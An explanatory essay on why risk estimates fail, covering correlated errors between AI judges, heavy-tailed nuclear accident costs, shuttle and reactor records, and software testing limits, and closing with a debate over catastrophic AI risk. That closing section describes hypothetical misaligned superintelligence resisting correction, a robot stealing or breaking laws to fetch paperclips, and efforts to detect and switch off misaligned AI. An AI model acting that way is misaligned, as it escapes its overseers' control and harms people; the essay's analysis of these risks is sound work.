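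Shared errors can greatly weaken a check. Suppose one model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong, and a second model with the same error rate checks it by answering the same questions. The check misses an error only if both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent and each question has three equally likely wrong options, this happens on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.3 per cent, of all questions. Now suppose the second model also fails 40 per cent of the questions the first model fails, because hard questions tend to be hard for both, and that their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time. The check then misses errors on 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4 per cent, of all questions, about seven times as many. The 60 per cent figure comes from Kim and colleagues, but the 40 per cent is an assumption.

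Kim and colleagues tested this kind of check by using one model as a judge and marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were mistaken. A weaker model is therefore a poor judge of a stronger one if it can only compare answers with its own. These results apply less to a checker that can run a program or look up a source.

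The same study simulates 20 employers, each of which interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Many of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, since any sensible method would reject some people everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has a worse chance with the other 19 employers than if the models' errors were independent.

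### Average loads and convex harm

Harm is convex when it grows faster than in proportion to its cause. For convex harm f and a varying load X, a standard mathematical result called Jensen's inequality states that

average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

Suppose harm is the square of the load. A constant load of 10 causes harm of 100 each day. A load that is 5 on half the days and 15 on the other half has the same average, but its average daily harm is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Compared with the constant load, each light day reduces the harm by 75 and each heavy day increases it by 125.

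When harm is the square of the load, calculating it from the average load underestimates the average harm by the variance of the load, which is 25 here. For other smooth curves, the error is roughly half the curve's second derivative at the average load, times the variance, so it grows with the curvature and the spread of the load. If harm grows with the cube of the load, as wind power does with wind speed, the same two loads give an average harm of 1,750, while the average load gives 1,000.

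An estimate based on average conditions can even miss the harm entirely. Suppose a sea wall holds back water up to 12 metres, and each metre above that causes $100 million of damage. If half of all storms raise the water to 5 metres and half to 15 metres, the average level is 10 metres, which does no damage. But each 15-metre storm causes $300 million of damage, so the average is $150 million per storm. When harm levels off as the load rises, as flood damage to a house does, using the average load overestimates the average harm.

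Varying conditions can also make parts fail together when no single event breaks them both. Suppose a pump never fails in normal weather but fails one time in ten during storms, which account for 1 per cent of demands. On average, it fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if two such pumps fail independently during storms, both will fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or once in 10,000, about the same as with a beta factor of 0.1. In any given weather, the chance that both pumps fail is the square of the chance that one does, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a square is larger than the square of the average when conditions vary. Knight and Leveson suggested a similar explanation for their programs, that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers into the same faults.

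Averaging over components can have the opposite effect. Todinov's *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?* (2023) considers parts of the same type that fail independently but differ in reliability because of age, supplier or material flaws. Suppose one valve fails 1 per cent of the time and another 19 per cent, an average of 10 per cent. A system that needs both valves fails 19.8 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 19 per cent calculated from the average. A system that can work with either valve fails only 0.19 per cent of the time, while the average gives 1 per cent. Using averages therefore overstates the failure risk of a system with a backup when one part is simply worse than the other, but understates it when bad conditions affect both parts at once.

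### Heavy tails and the cost of nuclear accidents

These calculations assume that the distribution of loads is known. In practice, people often estimate the average from past records, which is unreliable when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 accidents cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, so that the true average is about $11 million. A record of 100 accidents has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no $10 billion accident, and its average is then $1 million. If it contains one, its average is about $101 million. The errors cancel out over many records, but most single records give about one-eleventh of the true average.

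Nuclear accidents show a similar pattern. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents since 1946, of which Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of the total damage. Without it, the average cost per accident would be about 40 per cent as high. Accidents costing more than $20 million have become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, but the expected damage may not have fallen, because one accident can cost more than all the others combined.

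*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) connects the 60 per cent figure to a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails:

P(damage > x) is proportional to x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is below 1, the largest event typically accounts for about 1 − α of the total, so a share of 60 per cent suggests an α of 0.4. An accident is then about 40 per cent (10^(−0.4)) as likely to exceed ten times a given cost as to exceed the cost itself. Accidents in each tenfold range of costs therefore add about four times as much to the average as those in the range below, so the average cost of an accident in this model is infinite. Real damage must have some upper limit, but the average then depends mainly on that limit, and past accidents give little information about it.

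The value of 0.4 is uncertain because it depends on a single accident. The paper also concludes that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too extreme even for the heavy-tailed curve that fits the rest. It suggests that radiation releases above some threshold turn into runaway disasters. If so, one Pareto curve cannot describe both ordinary accidents and the largest ones. The evidence for such outliers is limited, because the shape of the curve for the 20 largest accidents weakens the statistical tests.

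The accident data also have weaknesses. The list is 75 per cent longer than the best earlier one, so previous researchers missed many accidents, and others may still be missing. The cost of an accident also depends on what an analyst counts, such as cleaning up the land or replacing the lost electricity. If Fukushima had cost half the listed amount, its share of the total would drop from 60 to 43 per cent and the estimate of α would rise to about 0.57, which still implies an infinite average. The largest accidents also stand out in the amount of radiation released, which doesn't depend on how analysts count costs.

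Leaving accidents off a list affects some measures more than others. If researchers found another 174 accidents, all of them cheap, the average cost per accident would fall by almost half, but the total damage per year of reactor operation would hardly change. Damage per year of operation is therefore safer to use when the list is incomplete, although a single accident like Fukushima can still more than double it.

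## Unknown risks and the weight of a clean record

Analysts who add up accident probabilities can include only the accidents they have thought of. In a study for NASA, Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk such totals leave out. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has identified, from underappreciated risks, which people know about but consider too unlikely to matter much. They attribute both shuttle accidents to underappreciated risks, since engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter.

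### Estimates compared with the record

Over 28 years, analysts and officials gave very different figures for the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight. The two from 1986 come from Feynman, the others from Benjamin and colleagues:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | SERA Inc., with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
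| 1986 | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Analysts later used the full model, with everything NASA had learned from both accidents, to estimate the risk at the time of each launch. For the first flight, in 1981, they got about 1 in 12. That is roughly 80 to 800 times the 1982 estimate, but only three times the 1983 one.

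The risk changed over the years, so the last estimates in the table describe a safer shuttle than the one that flew in 1981. The redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40 per cent. In the late 1990s, a workplace-safety directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35 per cent.

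The figure of 1 in 12 also comes from a model and may be too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger's last would have been only about 12 per cent.

Rocket launches provide much more data. Between 1957 and 1999, about 7 per cent of the 3,665 launches in 19 families of rockets failed. Fifteen of those families flew at least five times, and 21 of their 75 first-five launches failed (28 per cent). That is about four times the overall rate, but the overall rate depends heavily on the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which made 43 per cent of the launches. If each of the 15 families counts equally, the overall rate is about 12 per cent, and new rockets failed a little over twice as often.

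Benjamin and colleagues compare the predicted rate of core melts in nuclear reactors with the actual rate. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the risk at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

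Three accidents are a small sample. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4 per cent, so bad luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. The observed rate also depends on how accidents are counted. The prediction was for US reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Excluding it lowers the rate over the same reactor-years to about 1 in 7,500. Including Chernobyl and counting Fukushima's three core melts separately raises it to about 1 in 3,000.

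Few people write about the bridges and reactors whose safety estimates held up, so a list of famous disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Titan can't show how often estimates fail. Counts of launches and reactor-years partly solve this problem because they include the successes. But the researchers still chose which industries to count, and most of their data come from spaceflight. The rocket figures also compare early launches with later ones rather than with anyone's prediction.

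### Separating known from unknown risk

To work out how much of the risk was unknown, Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed what a careful analyst would have predicted at the time. For the shuttle, one of them took the hindsight model and changed the probabilities of two accidents, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a booster, to present-day values. They treated the new total as the known risk and the difference between the two totals as underappreciated risk. By this method, the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown before Challenger's last flight, and about three times what one would have shown before the 87th flight.

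The weak point is the use of present-day values, which describe the shuttle after NASA had worked on both problems. Nobody knows what values an analyst in 1981 would have used instead. The two estimates made in that period, 1 in 35 and at best 1 in 1,000, differ so much that the gap between predicted and actual risk could be small or enormous.

The number of accidents does not settle the question either. The researchers' fitted curve for known risks starts at about a 1 in 45 chance of loss per flight and falls slowly. Added up over the shuttle's 135 flights, it gives about two losses, the number NASA had. The better evidence for underappreciated risk is that both losses came from hazards people had considered unlikely.

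Most of the rockets never had a PRA, so there was no model to adjust. Benjamin and colleagues looked at how the failure rate fell over time in three rocket families. In effect, they treated the slow decline in later years as known risk, extended it back to the first launch, and attributed the extra early failures to unknown or underappreciated risk. By this method, the total risk at the first launch was about 10 times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, 3 times for the US Atlas rocket and about equal to it for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year.

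This method is itself an extrapolation, and it assumes that early failures surprised the engineers. Some may have been the kind of fault designers expected to find by flying. The initial failure rate also depends on how it is calculated. The researchers used the launches up to the tenth failure, which gives 10 failures in 19 launches for Atlas, but they acknowledge that other methods gave significantly higher and lower rates from the same data.

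The researchers class Fukushima as a known risk and the other two reactor accidents as unknown or underappreciated risks. At Three Mile Island, the 1975 study did not account for the poor instruments in the control room. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. That leaves one accident from known risks in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. But they concede that some people would call Fukushima underappreciated too, in which case known risks would have caused no core melts.

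They conclude that unknown and underappreciated risks in new complex systems range from about one to ten times the known risk, and are typically four times as large. The data strongly support the claim that new systems fail more often than mature ones. The factor of four is much less certain, because it depends on reconstructing predictions, most of which nobody made.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

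An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning, even if no accident is missing from the list. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

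Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000101

This is about 1 in 10 million, roughly 100 times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

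The effect matters mainly for very small probabilities. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, the same two numbers make almost no difference. An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues illustrate calculation errors with evidence that 1 to 2 per cent of hospital drug administrations involve a dose error, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, but they give the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected, so their own paper illustrates how a plausible mistake can survive. They argue that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken, a 10 per cent chance that a one-in-a-billion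 risk is really one in a million still raises the estimate about a hundredfold.

The main test case is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to rule out.

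Two researchers found a flaw in the RHIC argument after the machine had run for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Correcting this gave an even lower limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, and finding the flaw need not raise the estimated risk.

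*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to how officials handled another early analysis of the RHIC. The physicists who wrote it revised their flawed discussion of the risk, but the paper's author knew of no attempt by the laboratory to obtain a new authorisation based on the revision. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) lists safety arguments that physicists later had to abandon. In 1999, for example, they said no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to create black holes, but later theories undermined this claim.

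Estimates of more ordinary risks at colliders have failed too. In 2008, an accident at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva released helium into the insulation around its magnets. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the helium flow was about ten times the "maximum credible" flow in the earlier risk analysis.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody knows the two extra probabilities. Different guesses give very different answers for the same stated risk of one in a billion:

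| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence for the first number. An analysis of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. But collider physics may have a different error rate, and a serious error in a paper may not affect its conclusion about safety.

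The second number is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. If an argument fails, people must judge the danger from whatever else they know. The record cannot establish how likely a disaster was if it has never happened.

Anyone who refuses to guess and takes the one-in-a-billion figure at face value is still assuming that the second term is negligible. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, this assumption holds only if the chance of disaster after a flaw is well below 1 in a million, which also needs an argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with the development of AI, adds that when people can't put off a choice, risk management always has to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities.

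The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a very low estimate is unsupported than for replacing it. More may be possible in engineering. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. In their example, assessors are 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The highest risk consistent with those beliefs is about 1 in 100,000 per use. Claiming a failure rate below one in a billion would barely reduce that risk unless the assessors also became more confident.

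### What a run without failures proves

Use without accidents can gradually reduce this doubt, but slowly. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. When n is small, the exact limit is slightly lower:

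| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 (Titan's dives to the wreck) | About 1 in 5 |
| 24 (shuttle flights before Challenger's last) | About 1 in 9 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The shuttle's 24 safe flights were compatible with both a risk of 1 in 9 and management's figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA would have had to launch a shuttle every day for about 820 years without a loss to demonstrate management's figure by flying.

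The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. It holds only if the trials resemble future use and the failure rate stays the same. Titan did not meet the second condition, because its hull weakened during its life.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a more direct way to make a prediction. They assume a constant failure rate about which the observer starts with no information. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of lasting a further time t is

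t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

For separate trials, a similar formula puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. After 24 successful shuttle flights, it gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the next one. An engineer with prior knowledge of the system can justify more confidence, but the extra confidence comes from that knowledge, not from the flights.

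### The limits of software testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what these limits mean for aircraft computers. Suppose a program may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely run more than ten copies of an expensive system.

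Because testers usually fix the faults they find, they can try to predict later reliability from the improvement so far. In one experiment, removing faults cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it. On that line, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this projection assumes that the trend in the first 6 data points continues to the 23rd.

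Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In another program, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A mechanical engineer can often save time by testing a part under a heavier load than it will meet in use. If the part survives, it will probably survive lighter loads too. Software usually has no equivalent of a heavier load, because it can handle two inputs correctly and fail on a third much like them. Adding a safety margin to software is difficult for the same reason.

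The limits are less severe for a program that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from more than a million years to 1.3 years. They doubt this helps much with aircraft controls, which typically process ten or more inputs a second.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the tester can recognise a wrong answer. They also reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting one numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They did not say that extremely reliable software cannot exist.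 US telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but demonstrating that reliability took years of use in many places.

Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If a program handles 1,000 nearly identical inputs correctly, the last 999 may add very little. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor suspects that test results are related, a long enough run without failures can even reduce confidence that the failure rate is low. One explanation is that a perfect run may be a sign that the tests are repeating each other. The effect disappears if the assessor thinks the program may have no faults.

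### How success relaxes standards

The record of solid-fuel rockets did little to support NASA's belief in a risk of 1 in 100,000. A safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that with special care the rate might be slightly better than 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk from this source.

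NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that on a crewed flight "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Estimates of the main engines' chance of failure also differed widely. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

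Feynman used the engines' past surprises to estimate the risk from problems nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is a risk of about 1 in 500 for each engine on each mission, not counting known problems.

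He also found that preflight reviews gradually became less strict. Officials often argued that a risk was acceptable because the shuttle had already flown with it. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk stays at 1 in 6 if the player spins the cylinder again and rises to 1 in 5 if not.

How clean a record looks also depends on what counts as a failure. US aviation rules treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA proposed to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed. The change had some basis, because a crack takes time to grow and engineers could inspect the blades between flights. But it reclassified a safety warning as a maintenance problem, and nobody knew whether cracks always grew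 slowly enough for inspections to catch them.

Success can also make precautions look unnecessary. Feynman praised the team that checked the shuttle's flight software, which treated every error found in its final tests as serious. Yet managers had suggested cutting those tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Starbuck and Milliken, cited by Benjamin and colleagues, similarly argue that 24 successful flights made NASA confident enough to keep "fine-tuning" the shuttle until it broke.

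The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures at each step, and managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to the schedule. Each time they accepted some damage to the O-rings, they came to expect it on the next flight. Because they saw only small changes, they could eventually accept a level of damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

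Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that this explanation gives too much weight to culture and too little to power. On the night before the launch, some engineers still considered the cold dangerous, and managers overruled them. Feynman's findings offer some support to both explanations. He describes standards slipping through "apparently logical arguments", but says this happened so that NASA could certify flights in time. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Outside reviewers may see a danger that people inside no longer notice, but if managers overrule those who do notice, the reviewers also need the authority to stop a launch.

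The idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every large programme accepts some departures from its design, and most of these departures never cause a disaster. To show that normalization makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to count accepted anomalies in both the programmes that stayed safe and those that failed.

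## What reactor and rocket accidents can show about AI

People who expect great danger from advanced AI often compare it with reactors and spacecraft. Their argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI systems have strong interactions, feedback and conditions of use that nobody has tested.
2. People have tended to underestimate the risks of systems with these features.
3. AI resembles those systems closely enough for the same errors to recur.

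If all three claims hold, people are probably underestimating the risk from AI as well. The features AI has and the accuracy of past estimates are empirical questions. Most of the dispute is about whether the resemblance is close enough, which is partly a judgement about which differences matter.

There is good evidence that AI has at least some of these features. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they produce together. Developers also use AI to build AI, which creates a feedback loop of unknown strength.

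In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are critics of the pessimistic view, describe two AI systems that failed in untested conditions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had expected only a few exchanges. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

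Some AI risks lack these features. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a linear risk, because the harm follows directly from a person with bad intentions using a capable model. Analysts can study this sequence with traditional methods, though they may still misjudge its steps.

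The record of past estimates is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues' rule of thumb, that the risks analysts miss in new systems are about four times the known ones, is uncertain and rests mostly on spaceflight. It also fails for high estimates. It would raise an estimate of 1 in 1,000 that covers only known risks to 1 in 200, but it would raise 30 per cent to 150 per cent, which is impossible. Kraus mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. That estimate could be too low by at most half a percentage point.

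### Probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, not the systems that existed in 2025. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

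Alignment, the task of making an AI's goals match what people intend, can be compared with three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear chain reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin between a working reactor and a runaway one is narrow. In computer security, a defence has to withstand the strangest inputs an intelligent attacker can find, and with superintelligence the attacker could be the AI itself.

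Yudkowsky and Soares think these problems are so dangerous because of "the gap between before and after", a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can test and repair it. After the gap, a failure could kill everyone, so the methods must work the first time. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, describes the AI that people can safely test as operating in "a different regime" from the AI that matters. If so, the validated range would end before the dangerous conditions begin.

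They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try if they have a strong predictive theory. Their example is Chicago Pile-1, a reactor that stood in the middle of a city without a containment building. Young men who had left school early stacked its bricks. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the chain reaction, and adds that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little use without it. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, also contrasts physicists, who know the multiplication factor at which a reaction runs away, with AI developers, who don't know at what point a system becomes extremely dangerous. Nobody else knows either, and developers have only what the book calls "folk theories", such as Elon Musk's suggestion that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting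 part of it.

The contrast is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the book's. A good theory did not prevent the Chernobyl accident. The designers knew reactor physics, but their documents still gave the wrong sign for the void coefficient. The lack of a theory also does not show that a threshold exists. In an imaginary dialogue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a sceptic sees no reason to worry while scientists disagree about where the danger starts, and the other speaker replies that the disagreement is a reason to stop. That is a good answer for uranium, because the bricks in the dialogue already jump in power when people bring them together, a sign of a self-reinforcing process. With AI, people also disagree about whether a comparable threshold exists.

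Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that such analogies "only apply in narrow ways". In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they note that AI could be easier than a reactor in one way, because developers who understood their systems could choose how an AI thinks, while engineers can't choose the laws of physics. They then list ten ways in which superintelligence is harder to manage than nuclear weapons. For example, weapons do not plan, improve themselves or copy themselves. Kraus objects that this list is just another analogy, and adds in AI's favor that it has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants, while nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal. Counting the differences can't settle which is harder to manage, since one difference could outweigh all the others.

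### Complex systems and scaling up

AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that looking at what many hazardous technologies have in common is safer than relying on a single comparison, which may be misleading. They regard neural networks, the companies that run them and the research community around them as complex systems. Studying the parts of such systems one at a time would miss the risks that come from interactions, so Hendrycks and Woodside give great weight to indirect influences such as an organisation's safety culture.

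*Complex Systems for AI Safety*, from Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, warns that a small system that works safely may not stay safe when developers scale it up, because new behaviour can "switch on". But it considers scaling up a safe system more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch. It therefore advises scaling up cautiously, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the research.

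The Millennium Bridge was stable with 150 people walking on it but unstable with 170. The Delta rocket's early launches failed little or no more often than its later ones, but its designers had been able to learn from the failures of the Thor rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will be able to learn from a failed superintelligence in the same way.

The general version of the argument is weak because it is so broad. Ant colonies, brains, financial markets and power grids are all complex systems, but they differ greatly in how dangerous and how predictable they are. The claim that complex systems are hard to predict also becomes circular if people call a system complex because they can't predict it. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the interactions between a system's parts independently of how well people can predict its behavior.

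### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can control by fairly ordinary means, not as a humanlike mind that people must outwit, and they choose different precedents. For accidents, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but did not race to build power plants, because the harm from a plant accident is mostly local and the public in many countries turned against the industry. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

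Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that organisations adopt technology gradually, so they would correct dangerous behaviour long before giving a system control of something important. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Self-driving cars developed gradually over more than two decades, with each improvement allowing tests in more realistic conditions. Cruise released its cars more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had worse safety results. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a large part of why it fell behind.

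They also recommend controls from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops a system when a measurement passes a limit, and stock exchanges now use them to halt trading after sudden price falls. A rule of "least privilege" gives each program only the access it needs. These controls partly answer the point about missing theory, because a fuse can protect a house even if no one understands what caused the fault. Their designers still need to understand the danger correctly. In the Iberian blackout, protective relays helped to spread the failure.

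In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that they think research could show whether the risk is zero. Further measurements similarly resolved the uncertainty about the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Calling a risk speculative in this sense does not indicate how large it is. Astronomers had good reason to keep watching an asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of impact, and Adler considers even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of superintelligence killing everyone far too high to tolerate.

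Gradual adoption protects people only if problems show up in the early stages. Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool on patients when its poor performance became known. Social media is another example, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but research on whether social media causes harm is still inconclusive, so neither the market nor regulators responded as quickly.

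In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They worry about attackers using AI against poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. This concerns deliberate misuse more than accidents, but it shows that they do not use "normal" to mean harmless.

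### Testing, fixing and releasing software

AI has some safety advantages over rockets. NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches, or centuries of daily flights, to demonstrate its managers' estimated failure risk of 1 in 100,000. A developer who can run one independent test a second can complete that many tests in three and a half days. The developer can also stop training, examine the model, add new test cases and change the design. Kraus uses this ability to intervene as an argument against another of the book's analogies, which compares AI training with natural selection. Evolution had no engineer supervising it.

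Developers can also correct a model after release if they run it on their own servers, although they can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Releasing a model to a few users at first limits the harm from faults that testing missed. Each generation of AI can also help test the next. Kraus thinks this could keep working unless there is a clean break between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill everyone. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect such a break.

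According to Adler, they think alignment is possible and that people could solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if failures left someone alive to try again. A failed Mars landing costs hundreds of millions of dollars and sets the space agency back a few years, but the agency can send another probe. Adler argues that a system for detecting a misaligned AI early, so that people could switch it off, would also have to work on the first try that matters. But Adler admits to being torn, because it seems that some such safeguard ought to help.

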